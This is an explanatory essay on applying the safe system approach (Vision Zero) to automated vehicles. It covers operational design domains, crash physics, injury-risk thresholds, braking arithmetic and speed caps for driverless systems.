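# Operational design domains as environment design for automated drivers

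## What is the safe system approach, and what is an operational design domain?

The safe system approach is a way of making road safety policy based on the assumption that people will keep making mistakes in traffic. Those who build and run the roads, make the vehicles and set the speed limits are expected to do so in ways that keep ordinary mistakes from killing or seriously injuring anyone. In automated driving, an operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions (roads, area, speed, weather, time of day, traffic) in which a manufacturer has designed a system to drive without a person. Both ideas start from a driver with limits and look to the driver's surroundings for part of the remedy, but they treat those surroundings quite differently.

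### Vision Zero and the designers' responsibility

PIARC's *Safe System*, a chapter of the World Road Association's safety manual, traces the safe system approach to the Netherlands and Sweden. In October 1997 the Swedish parliament passed, by a large majority, a road safety bill founded on Vision Zero, the aim that eventually nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. Claes Tingvall, one of the policy's architects, and Haworth explained it to an Australian audience in *Vision Zero* (1999). They wrote that zero describes the finished system and is not a target for a particular year. Planners are to choose today's measures with that finished system in mind. The policy concerns deaths and injuries from which the victim does not recover within a certain time, and largely leaves aside vehicle damage and injuries that heal sooner.

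*How dreams can become reality*, published by the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket) for the policy's twentieth anniversary, includes a story from Tingvall's earlier career that shows the attitude the policy replaced. After a crash involving a concrete foundation, a regional director told him that an identical one would be built in its place. The director reasoned that the driver had caused the crash, and that removing the concrete would be tantamount to admitting guilt.

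Vision Zero divides responsibility differently, in three clauses that Tingvall and Haworth reproduce. In paraphrase:

1. The system's designers always carry the ultimate responsibility for its design, operation and use, and therefore for how safe the whole of it is.
2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If road users break the rules, whether from ignorance, unwillingness or inability, or if injuries happen anyway, the designers must take further steps against death and serious injury.

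The last clause is unusual because it sends the problem back to the designers when someone breaks a rule, and it treats a rule that people predictably break as a design problem. Under an ordinary traffic code, a broken rule settles the matter, since somebody is at fault and the law can act. Trafikverket's *Vision Zero* counts road management bodies, vehicle manufacturers, legislators, commercial transport operators and the police among the designers. Turning the principle into a formal duty proved harder than announcing it. Belin and Tillgren's *Vision Zero* follows the attempt to legislate for designers' responsibility from 1997 to 2009. Its subtitle describes the innovation as "dashed by interest conflicts" but adds that it may prevail in the end.

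Tingvall and Haworth treat injury as a dose-response relation in which the dose is mechanical force. Injury can be avoided by preventing the crash or by keeping its force below what a person can tolerate. Because they assume that some crashes will always happen, they make human tolerance the design limit and derive the permitted speed from it (about 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians can meet). PIARC contrasts this with older practice, in which a road authority decides that traffic should travel from A to B at 100 km/h and then makes what improvements it can. A safe system authority works out the speed at which a crash on that road would not kill or seriously injure anyone, and allows higher speeds only after changing the road, for example by adding a median barrier to prevent head-on collisions.

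### A roundabout in place of traffic lights

At a crossroads with signals, a driver who misses a red light may enter at full speed and strike another car squarely in the side. The red light protects people only when drivers obey it.

Now suppose the road authority replaces the signals with a roundabout. Hu's *Roundabouts*, a review for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, explains that in towns the entry curve is sharp enough to slow cars to about 15–20 mph (24–32 km/h), and everyone circulates in the same direction, so right-angle, left-turn and head-on crashes all but disappear. Drivers still fail to give way, but any crash is likely to be milder, partly because the cars meet at a shallower angle. At 30 degrees, only half of the striking car's speed is directed into the other car's side, compared with all of it at 90 degrees, so the energy of that sideways component falls to a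 quarter.

The Federal Highway Administration in the United States reports that this conversion to a roundabout reduces all crashes by 48 percent and crashes that injure or kill by 78 percent. Since crashes fall to 52 percent of their old number and injurious crashes to 22 percent, a crash that still happens is less than half as likely to hurt somebody as one before the conversion (0.22 divided by 0.52 is about 0.42). Tingvall and Haworth went further. For them, a safe intersection is one where no possible crash leads to serious loss of health, and it might have more crashes than a less safe design.

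The evidence is weaker for bigger roundabouts. Hu reports that two-lane designs have brought smaller reductions in crashes than single-lane ones, and in some studies increases, although crashes at two-lane roundabouts in Washington State fell by an average of 9 percent a year as drivers got used to them. *Evidence of Mixed Safety Performance among Roundabouts Converted from Signalized Intersections* (Russo and colleagues, 2014) notes that a roundabout cuts the points where paths conflict from 32 to 8, but that results at busy junctions are less conclusive. The design also doesn't work on drivers who don't notice it. Collisions with the central island are a common type of crash in Hu's review, often at unsafe speeds, and some of those drivers may not have seen the roundabout in time to slow down.

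A safe road also has conditions of use. Tingvall and Haworth concede that an intersection may be safe only for people wearing seat belts in a reasonably crashworthy car, and that making roads safe for unbelted people may be unrealistic. They propose defining such conditions openly and then ensuring that they are met, for instance with interlocks that stop a car from starting until its occupants have buckled up.

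### Automated driving in SAE's terms

Most of the vocabulary for automated driving comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers usually call J3016. SAE is a professional body for vehicle engineers. The taxonomy classifies systems but imposes no requirements on them.

SAE's levels of driving automation describe how a person and a system divide the driving task. This task is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It doesn't include choosing a destination or departure time. At Level 0, the person does the whole task. At Level 1, the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person keeps watching the road and remains the driver. From Level 3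 upwards, the system performs the entire task while it is switched on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS). Level 3 still needs a person who is ready to take over when the system asks. Level 4 does not, but it works only under certain conditions. Level 5 would work wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. The manufacturer assigns the level as a statement of design intent, and SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it.

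Level 3 and Level 4 systems differ in their fallback, which is the response when something in the system breaks or conditions no longer match what it was designed for. A Level 3 system asks the person to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition* on its own, meaning a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

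SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition covers both a vehicle that stops in its own lane and one that leaves the traffic and returns to its depot. A car stopped in a motorway lane therefore meets the definition, though it may be a new hazard for everyone behind it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to rank the possible stopping places in a hierarchy, from an active traffic lane through narrow and wide shoulders to a parking lot or the front of a hospital emergency department.

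### The operational design domain

SAE defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of it, is specifically designed to function. These conditions can include limits on weather, geography or time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The manufacturer defines the domain and usually restricts it because of technical limits, but SAE acknowledges that revenue and risk management can also influence the choice.

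The *operational domain*, without "design", is wider than the ODD and covers the conditions a vehicle may actually meet, whether or not anyone designed it for them. SAE does not define this term, and Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, blames some of the field's confusion on the omission. Shakeri describes the world by attributes, each with a range of possible values $D_1, D_2, \dots, D_n$. The operational domain is every combination of values, $D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$, and the ODD is the subset in which the designers intend the system to work safely.

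His example is a system for motorways without pedestrians, at up to 60 km/h. If the road can be a motorway, a regional road or a rural road, and pedestrians can be present or absent, there are six combinations. The ODD includes only one of them and adds a speed limit.

Shakeri's condition in words is that the road *prohibits* pedestrians, but the symbolic version requires that no pedestrian is *present*. An operator can choose a road where walking is illegal, but nobody can guarantee that a stranded motorist won't get out and walk along it. If one does, the vehicle is outside its domain even though it hasn't made a wrong turn. This is an *ODD exit*, which occurs when the actual conditions stop matching the design while the system is driving. Weather causes ODD exits more often.

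SAE allows for brief changes in conditions. A Level 3 feature that needs visible lane lines may continue over a short faded stretch, using its map or the car ahead, and hand over to the person only when the lines stay missing for longer. The ADS determines when a change is serious enough to need the fallback. The vehicle may also keep driving outside its domain for a while, because it has to reach a place to stop.

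### One robotaxi's domain

Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has to describe its domain to the California authorities. The August 2026 version lists freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, and includes roads with any speed limit (Waymo, 2026). Most of the visible restrictions are geographic and shown on a map. Waymo's published map of Northern California uses a lighter shade for the territory that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles added in November 2025. According to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*, the service grew that month to cover more than 260 square miles of the Bay Area.

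An ODD is an outer bound, and an operator may keep its service well inside it. According to Waymo, its entries for road type and speed had not changed since the department approved them in March 2025. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported that the company began offering passengers freeway trips in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix only in November 2025, and at first only to some riders.

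It is not settled whether the geographic area of operation is part of the ODD. Waymo's filings include it. A proposal for international guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would allow a new area to fall within an existing ODD if the developer has considered the conditions there. This would not extend to an area with different traffic laws or driving habits.

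### Changing an environment and selecting one

A roundabout changes the place where drivers make mistakes. It affects attentive and careless drivers alike, and it protects the people they might hit. An operational design domain mostly leaves places as they are and determines which of them the vehicle will encounter. When Waymo limits its vehicles to part of California, the junctions inside that area, which road authorities built for human drivers, stay as dangerous as they were, and so do the junctions outside it.

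The word "mostly" is needed because a speed condition, such as "up to 60 km/h", restricts the vehicle rather than selecting its surroundings. It also reduces the force of any crash that still occurs, which is the kind of protection Vision Zero requires. In other cases, the environment has been built to suit the machine. SAE points out that driverless airport shuttles have run for decades at what is now Level 4, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. In such a system, the same construction defines the domain and makes the route safe.

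On open streets, an operational design domain is usually enforced by the software of the automated driver it confines, rather than by physical features such as a roundabout's kerbs and curves. According to SAE, Level 3 and Level 4 features monitor their own limits and prevent themselves from operating beyond them. The protection therefore depends on the system it is meant to constrain, so a sensor fault that makes a vehicle drive badly in fog may also keep it from detecting the fog.

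An operational design domain also disturbs Vision Zero's division of responsibility between designers, who set the rules, and road users, who sometimes break them. With a robotaxi, one company may write the limits, build the driver that has to keep to them and run the fleet, while the authority that could rebuild the junction may have no part in the decision. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to SAE's terms, calls a stated level and domain a promise by the developer to the public. Applying Vision Zero means asking what happens when that promise fails, and whether someone crossing the road at that moment survives. A well-built roundabout gives that person some protection even from a driver who breaks the rules, but it is much less clear how much protection a map and a list of conditions can give on streets that nobody has altered.

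## At what speeds do people survive a crash?

A moving car can do harm because of its kinetic energy:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$$

Here $m$ is mass in kilograms, $v$ is speed in metres per second and $E$ is energy in joules. A 1,500 kg car has about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h and about 579 kilojoules at 100 km/h. Doubling the mass doubles the energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it because the formula squares the speed. For comparison, a person who falls about 10 metres lands at 50 km/h, and one who falls about 39 metres lands at 100 km/h.

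A car moving twice as fast has four times the kinetic energy. Brakes remove a roughly fixed amount of energy per metre, so the car also needs four times the distance to stop. Any energy left at impact crushes metal, pushes vehicles and injures people.

### Travel speed, impact speed, closing speed and delta-v

Crash research uses "speed" to mean four things, and much of the disagreement over safe speeds comes from mixing them up. *Travel speed* is how fast a vehicle was going before anyone reacted. *Impact speed* is how fast it was going when it hit, after any braking. *Closing speed* is the two parties' speed relative to each other, so in a head-on crash it is the sum of their impact speeds. *Delta-v* is the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision.

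Delta-v, the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash, is the best guide to how badly its occupants will be hurt. *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity, illustrates delta-v with simple collisions. A car that hits a pedestrian barely slows down, while the pedestrian's velocity changes by nearly the car's whole speed. If the car hits the side of a stationary lorry, almost all of the change in velocity is the car's. If it hits an identical stationary car at 40 mph, each car's velocity changes by about 20 mph.

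Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues (2015), in *Proposed vehicle impact speed*, a paper for an Australasian road safety conference, use a formula that covers all such cases, provided the two vehicles do not bounce apart. For vehicle 1,

$$\Delta v_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\sqrt{V_1^2+V_2^2-2V_1V_2\cos\phi}$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the impact speeds and $\phi$ is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the closing speed, and the fraction in front of it is vehicle 1's share. Suppose a 1,500 kg car and a 3,500 kg car meet head-on, each at 50 km/h. The closing speed is 100 km/h. The lighter car's velocity changes by 70 km/h, which means that it ends up going backwards at 20, and the heavier car's changes by only 30. Both drivers were travelling at the same speed, but one of them is in a far worse crash.

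### The 30, 50 and 70 km/h thresholds

Tingvall and Haworth proposed long-term maximum travel speeds that assumed the best available vehicle design and that everyone wore a seat belt. They allowed 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians can meet, 50 km/h at intersections where one car can hit another in the side, 70 km/h on roads where cars can meet head-on, and 100 km/h or more where neither side nor head-on crashes between cars can happen. The speed for side crashes is lower than for head-on crashes because a car has a crumple zone in front of its occupants and very little beside them.

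The numbers spread through road safety policy as "survivable" speeds, but there was little evidence behind them. In 2023 a Swedish expert group that included Tingvall himself looked back on them in *Proposed speed limits for the 2030 motor vehicle* (Rizzi, Boström and colleagues). The paper acknowledges that nobody originally had the crash data to validate the speeds, and describes them as aspirations.

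Jurewicz and colleagues are more critical of the version that Australian and New Zealand policymakers adopted. It came from three curves in a 2005 conference paper by Per Wramborg, which put the risk of death at 10 percent at 30, 50 and 70 km/h. Tingvall and Haworth had attached no percentage to their speeds, and Wramborg gave no source for the curves. The curves covered only deaths, although a safe system is also supposed to prevent serious injuries, and it was unclear whether "collision speed" meant the speed of one vehicle or the closing speed of two. Ten percent was also a strange standard of safety, because on 80 km/h roads in the Australian state of Victoria, between 1 and 7 percent of crashes with casualties were fatal, depending on the type of crash. A road built to the 10 percent threshold could therefore be deadlier than the roads already in use.

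To replace Wramborg's curves, Jurewicz and colleagues took American research that related delta-v to serious injury and used the formula above to convert it into impact speeds, assuming cars of equal weight. The critical speed changed most for head-on crashes, falling from 70 to 30 km/h. These were the least dangerous of the three crash types in Wramborg's curves, but the new estimates put them level with side impacts because each car loses all its speed at once.

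The paper acknowledges that these estimates have weaknesses too. The American data covered only belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55, and the pedestrian curve used crashes from the 1960s and 1970s. The paper rounds everything to the nearest 5 km/h and describes the results as indicative only. They are probably more useful for comparing designs. On a roundabout where traffic circulates at 40 km/h, for instance, a car entering at an angle of 70 degrees should be doing no more than 30 km/h, but one entering at 30 degrees could be doing 60 km/h.

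### The 10 percent convention

Most recent studies define a safe speed as one at which a crash carries a 10 percent risk of a MAIS3+ injury. The Abbreviated Injury Scale runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), and MAIS3+ means that a person's worst injury rates at least 3 (serious).

It is odd to call a one-in-ten chance of serious injury safe, but the Road Safety Foundation defends the convention because serious injuries at low speeds are rare, so the bottom end of any risk curve rests on few cases. Research by Doecke and colleagues on American head-on crashes illustrates the problem. Rizzi and colleagues and the Road Safety Foundation both cite it for a 10 percent risk when each car is travelling at 53 km/h, but for a 1 percent risk Rizzi and colleagues cite 28 km/h and the foundation cites 17 km/h.

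*TARGET setting for high severity collisions* (Campolettano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applies the 10 percent convention to newer data, using German crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and American crashes for people in cars. All five authors work for Waymo.

| Type of crash | Tingvall and Haworth: travel speed, km/h | Jurewicz and colleagues: impact speed, km/h | Campolettano and colleagues, km/h |
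|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 | 20 | 34 (impact speed) |
| Car and cyclist or motorcyclist | – | 20 (provisional) | 49 (impact speed) |
| Side impact | 50 | 30 | 73 (closing speed) |
| Head-on | 70 | 30 | 99 (closing speed) |
| Rear-end | – | 55 | 126 (closing speed) |

The last column looks far more permissive than the others largely because it gives closing speeds rather than the speed of each car. Two cars that meet head-on at a closing speed of 99 km/h are each doing about 50 km/h. Two that cross at right angles with a closing speed of 73 km/h are each doing about 52, which is close to Tingvall and Haworth's 50. Campolettano and colleagues say their values are consistent with earlier ones and validate them. That is reasonable for side impacts but harder to accept for head-on crashes, where their result is 20 km/h per car below the 1999 figure and 20 above the 2015 one.

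The rear-end figure needs more caution because MAIS3+ leaves out most whiplash. A neck injury can rate 1 on the scale and still cause problems for years. Rizzi and colleagues count long-term whiplash as a harm to prevent, and would limit the difference in speed between two cars in a rear-end crash to 30 km/h, less than a quarter of the 126 km/h figure.

Waymo has an interest in where these thresholds are set, since a higher threshold makes any given speed look safer. Its researchers' figure for pedestrians, 34 km/h, is higher than the others. Lubbe and colleagues at Autoliv, a maker of airbags and seat belts, also used German data and arrived at 29 km/h for a 46-year-old, according to the Road Safety Foundation. This difference doesn't show that 34 km/h is wrong, because studies differ in whom they include and what they count as a crash. A sample that includes only crashes with injuries will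 make low speeds look more dangerous than one that also includes crashes without injuries.

### Age and the shape of the vehicle

The German data may also be a poor guide to American streets. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 recent American crashes for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They found a 10 percent risk of MAIS3+ injury at 24 km/h and a 50 percent risk at 49 km/h. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, their risk curve is approximately

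$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,0.460-0.091(v-42.8)}}$$

with $v$ the impact speed in km/h. The curve is S-shaped: almost flat at walking pace, steepest near the middle, and flat again once serious injury is nearly certain.

The height of the vehicle's front changes how the risk rises with speed. A low bonnet tends to scoop a pedestrian up, while a tall one hits the torso and is more likely to throw the person forward, into the vehicle's path. Monfort and Mueller compared a car of median height with a pickup truck of median height, whose bonnet was about 33 cm higher at the front edge. The risk reaches 10 percent at similar speeds, 25 km/h for the car and 23 km/h for the pickup, but at 56 km/h it is 52 percent with the car and 90 percent with the pickup. The 10 percent threshold alone therefore barely shows the effect of vehicle shape. The 90 percent figure is a model's estimate from a sample with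 just 18 pickups, but it fits earlier findings on tall vehicles. Monfort and Mueller's curve for passenger cars alone was close to the German one.

Age affects the risk of injury at every speed. With Monfort and Mueller's coefficients, the 10 percent threshold for a 75-year-old pedestrian is roughly 13 km/h. Campolettano and colleagues also found that the safe speed is lower for older people and for some seating positions inside a car. Three of the same Waymo researchers worked with Schubert, Babisch and colleagues on a study of German pedestrian crashes, *Passenger and heavy vehicle collisions with pedestrians*. It found that children are at higher risk than young adults and that the oldest pedestrians have the highest risk of serious injury. It also found that trucks and buses are more likely than cars to cause serious injuries at low speed. The underside of the vehicle caused 20 percent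 of the worst injuries in crashes with heavy vehicles, against 6 percent with passenger vehicles. A single safe speed for all pedestrians therefore gives the least protection to children and older people, who are often the most likely to be on foot near a school or a hospital.

### How braking changes the impact speed

Vision Zero at first treated travel speed and impact speed as the same thing. To separate them, suppose that an obstacle is standing $d$ metres ahead when the driver or the machine detects it. The car covers $vt$ metres during a delay of $t$ seconds before the brakes take hold, which leaves $d - vt$ metres for braking. Each metre of braking at a deceleration $a$ takes $2a$ off the square of the speed, so

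$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - vt)}$$

If the quantity under the root is zero or negative, the car stops in time.

Rizzi and colleagues assume that the automatic brakes of a 2030 car will act after a delay of 0.5 seconds and slow the car at 7 m/s². If an obstacle is 25 metres away, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in just under 21 metres and avoids it. At 60 km/h (16.7 m/s), the car travels 8.3 metres before braking, which leaves 16.7 metres. Braking over that distance reduces the square of its speed from 278 to 44 m²/s², so it hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h. A car that starts at 70 km/h hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

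So driving at 70 km/h instead of 60 adds 22 km/h to the impact speed. On Monfort and Mueller's curve, a pedestrian's risk of serious injury is 10 percent if hit by the slower car and a little under 50 percent if hit by the faster one.

A longer delay or a slippery road has much the same effect as extra speed. If the delay were 1.5 seconds, the car doing 50 km/h would hit the obstacle at about 42 km/h instead of stopping. With the half-second delay but a road that allowed only 4 m/s² of braking, it would hit at about 25 km/h. This is one reason speed caps for automated vehicles are hard to judge without knowing the weather and the view ahead.

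### Working backwards to a speed limit

A safe system authority, which starts from what a person can tolerate, needs the formula the other way round. Solving it for $v$ gives

$$v = \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad + v_{\text{impact}}^2} - at$$

A car that detects an obstacle at 25 metres and must never hit it can travel at up to 56 km/h. If the authority is willing to accept an impact at 30 km/h, which might well injure a pedestrian, the limit rises by only 6 km/h, to 62 km/h. Detection distance matters much more. For a car that must stop in time, the limit falls to 32 km/h if it detects the person at 10 metres, and to 20 km/h at 5 metres.

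In 2011, Volvo and the Swedish Transport Administration factored automatic braking into speed limits. *Cars are driven on roads, joint visions and modern technologies*, by Eugensson, Ivarsson and colleagues, allowed for the speed that a 2020 car's automatic brakes would remove before a collision. Rizzi and colleagues explain that this made higher travel speeds acceptable, because the car would already have slowed before impact. The approach still relied on occupants wearing their belts and drivers obeying the limit.

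The Swedish expert group updated the method for cars of model year 2030, which it expects to be the minimum standard in the Swedish fleet by about 2050. For several kinds of crash, the group uses simple arithmetic.

| What the car may hit | Tolerable impact speed, km/h | Speed removed by braking, km/h | Travel speed, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Oncoming heavy vehicle | 30 | 20 | 50 |
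| Cyclist | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Moose, on a road with cleared verges | 60 | 20 | 80 |

The group set the tolerable impact speed for pedestrians at zero, because even a slow car can knock someone down and hitting the road can then cause serious injury. The car must therefore always stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The group allows 40 km/h in towns, but only where the car's sensors have a clear view and nobody could step into its path within one or two seconds. Where parked cars line the kerb, or where people and vehicles share the space, the limit drops to 5–7 km/h. The lower limit agrees with the braking formula, by which a car stops in about a metre from 6 km/h but needs more than 14 metres from 40 km/h.

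The group also moved responsibility for speed from the driver to the car. Its 2030 car cannot go faster than the speed from which it could stop within its sensor horizon, taken as the distance it covers in three seconds. The driver cannot override this limit. With a half-second delay, the maximum speed in metres per second is five times the available braking in m/s². On a dry road that allows 126 km/h, so the rule hardly matters, but on a surface that gives only 2 m/s² of braking, it limits the car to 36 km/h. The top speed still depends on the road, and the group recommends 50 to 80 km/h without barriers and allows 100 km/h or more with continuous barriers in the middle and along both sides.

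Seven experts agreed on these limits using their judgement, not an analysis of crashes. The 60 km/h they consider tolerable in a head-on collision is above the 53 km/h at which Doecke and colleagues found a 10 percent risk, so it depends on cars getting better at protecting their occupants. The 20 km/h for braking is also open to doubt, because it assumes that the system recognises the danger one second before impact. The group concedes that this will be hard to achieve when only the corners of the two cars overlap.

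The Road Safety Foundation convened a British panel, which did not count on any braking before a crash. In Lubbe and colleagues' German data, cars had slowed by an average of only 10 km/h before hitting another car and 6 km/h before hitting a pedestrian. The British panel recommended 30 mph (48 km/h) on undivided roads used only by cars, and 20 mph (32 km/h) where there are also heavy goods vehicles. The Swedish group's figure for undivided roads used only by cars was 80 km/h.

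For an automated vehicle on a public road today, the British assumption is the safer one in a head-on crash, because the vehicle's designers can guarantee its braking but not the oncoming car's. If two cars of equal weight are each travelling at 80 km/h and both slow by 20 km/h before impact, each has a delta-v of 60 km/h. If only the automated car brakes, the closing speed is 140 km/h and each car has a delta-v of 70 km/h. That is close to the 76 km/h at which Doecke and colleagues found that half of head-on crashes cause serious injury.

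## What does capping an automated vehicle's speed achieve?

A speed cap prevents some crashes by shortening the vehicle's stopping distance, and it lowers the impact speed in those that still happen. Many human drivers exceed posted limits, but an automated vehicle can keep to its cap on every trip if its software and map are right. The difficulty is deciding how low to set the cap.

### Speed and sensing distance

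Most countries base their traffic rules on the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. Article 13 requires drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. People often ignore this rule, usually without consequences. They drive at night faster than their headlights allow, and they pass a standing bus without slowing, although they know that a child may run out from behind it. A company that programs an automated vehicle has to decide in advance whether the vehicle will take the same risks on every trip, and the company would struggle to defend software that deliberately breaks the rule.

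For a machine that must always be able to stop, the highest permissible speed comes from the earlier formula for a speed limit, with the impact speed set to zero:

$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

Here $d$ is the clear distance ahead, $a$ is the braking deceleration, and $t$ is the delay before the brakes act. The table shows how the answer changes with each.

| Clear distance, m | Delay, s | Braking, m/s² | Highest speed, km/h |
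|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 7 (hard, dry road) | 56 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7 | 123 |
| 25 | 1.5 | 7 | 39 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 4 (slippery road) | 44 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 2 (gentle) | 33 |

Quadrupling the sensing range only slightly more than doubles the permissible speed, because stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. The permissible speed also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. If it never brakes harder than its passengers find comfortable, it is limited to 33 km/h where emergency braking would allow 56 km/h.

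The distance $d$ is easy to overstate. A sensor that detects a lorry at 200 metres may not detect a person in dark clothes until much later, and the cap has to be set for the obstacle that is hardest to detect. Sensor reliability also matters, mostly because it affects the delay. If a sensor produces false alarms, designers may make the software wait for several consistent readings before it brakes, and the vehicle uses up distance during that wait. The vehicle also has to respond correctly to what it detects. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's news release *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its system at first struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross its path, and finally failed to take the right evasive action.

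Where something blocks the view, $d$ is the distance to the nearest place from which an unseen person could step out. Beside a row of parked cars, that may be a metre or two, however good the sensors are. The vehicle's speed then depends largely on what counts as "foreseeable". If a child behind every parked van is foreseeable, the vehicle has to drive very slowly down most city streets, but it can travel at close to the ordinary limit if only visible children count.

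The Vienna rule is also stricter than Vision Zero, which allows crashes as long as nobody suffers lasting harm. An automated vehicle that obeyed the rule literally would often drive more slowly than the traffic around it. A government could respond by slowing human drivers, keeping them out of certain areas or building separate lanes for automated vehicles. Roadside sensors could lengthen $d$ by detecting objects around corners, but the vehicle's safety would then depend on equipment that someone else must maintain.

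### Caps in rules and products

UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, began in 2020 with a speed cap of 60 km/h. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. Systems approved for higher speeds must detect what is farther ahead, with a minimum range of 46 metres for 60 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h.

With a half-second delay and hard braking on a dry road, a vehicle could stop within 46 metres from 80 km/h and within 150 metres from about 153 km/h, so the caps of 60 and 130 km/h both leave a margin. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s² of braking, those speeds fall to 62 and 118 km/h. The old 60 km/h cap was therefore low enough for wet roads without adjustment. A vehicle travelling at 130 km/h has to recognise the slippery surface and slow down, as the regulation requires, so the protection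 depends on the system's judgement of the weather.

Carmakers have raised the top speeds of their automated systems more slowly than the UN has raised its limit. Mercedes-Benz launched its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 with a top speed of 60 km/h. At the end of 2024, the German authorities approved a version for 95 km/h, still 35 km/h below the UN limit.

China's industry ministry issued the country's first permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025. Each permit sets a maximum speed and names the expressways where the car may drive itself. A Changan Deepal saloon may do so at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and an Arcfox saloon at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. The lower cap applies in traffic jams, when the cars around the Deepal are also slow. The same cap would be far more dangerous on a free-flowing expressway.

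Driverless shuttles have had much lower caps. Operators have commonly run the small electric buses made by the French companies EasyMile and Navya at no more than about 25 km/h, on short fixed routes. American law has a class of "low-speed vehicles" with a top speed of 25 mph (40 km/h), which are exempt from most of the crash protection standards for ordinary cars. The delivery robots that Nuro received permission to build in 2020 belong to this class. For such vehicles, the cap replaces some of the crash protection. This protects people outside the vehicle only if it is also designed to limit injury to anyone it hits, and it protects any occupants only if other traffic is slow as well.

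The National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO), which represents transport departments in North American cities, has called for low speed limits for automated vehicles on urban streets. On a street with one lane in each direction, a capped vehicle also makes the human drivers behind it slow down. Robotaxi companies have not generally accepted a special cap. Waymo's operational design domain in California, for example, includes roads with any speed limit.

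Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, so the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver. In the versions released in the autumn of 2025, that person selects a speed profile, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Profiles towards the "Mad Max" end drive faster and overtake more. After drivers posted videos of cars exceeding the limit in "Mad Max", the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, said it was in contact with Tesla for more information. Such profiles let a person's impatience directly affect how the car drives. Tesla's defence is that the person is supervising and can intervene, but it could not say this of a car with nobody at the wheel.

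### How many crashes automation would prevent if it drove as people do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied the effect of such preferences in 2020, when few driverless cars were carrying passengers. In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) started from the common claim that driver error is the final failure in 94 percent of crashes, which supporters of automation often took to mean that machines would eliminate nearly all crashes. The paper tested a narrower assumption, that automated vehicles would see better than people and never be drunk, ill or asleep, but would otherwise make the same choices as people.

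The data came from a federal survey of 5,471 crashes between 2005 and 2007. According to Mueller's (2022) presentation of the same work, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, these crashes were reported to the police between 6 a.m. and midnight, and in each, at least one vehicle needed towing and someone had called an ambulance. Mueller and her co-authors used the case files to sort the drivers' errors into five categories: perceiving, predicting, planning and deciding, carrying out a manoeuvre, and incapacitation.

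Errors of perception alone accounted for 23 percent of crashes, and incapacitation for another 10 percent, so machines with perfect sensors could prevent about a third. The crashes that could remain include those involving planning and deciding, which made up 41 percent of all crashes. The researchers put speeding (23 percent of all crashes) and illegal manoeuvres (15 percent) in this category. Errors in carrying out a manoeuvre contributed to 23 percent of crashes, and errors of prediction to 17 percent. These shares overlap because a crash can have several causes.

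The figure for speeding gives a rough upper limit on how many more crashes better speed choices could prevent. If eliminating speeding had prevented every crash that involved it, the preventable share would rise from 33 to 56 percent. If eliminating illegal manoeuvres had also prevented every crash that involved them, the share would reach 71 percent at most. The true gains would be smaller because some speeding drivers would have crashed anyway.

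News outlets reported at the time that self-driving cars would prevent only a third of crashes, and the industry group Partners for Automated Vehicle Education objected that no company planned to build cars that speed or break the law. The objection was fair, and the researchers had said explicitly that the one-third figure depended on the vehicles copying human choices. IIHS wanted designers to put safety before riders' preferences, and to have the vehicles drive more slowly than people do where there are many pedestrians or the view is poor. Tesla's profiles have since shown that the worry about preferences was reasonable. The study is now dated as a forecast because it used crashes from before automatic braking was common. It also left out the hours after midnight, when drunk drivers make up more of the traffic, so it probably understated the share of crashes that automated vehicles would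 prevent.

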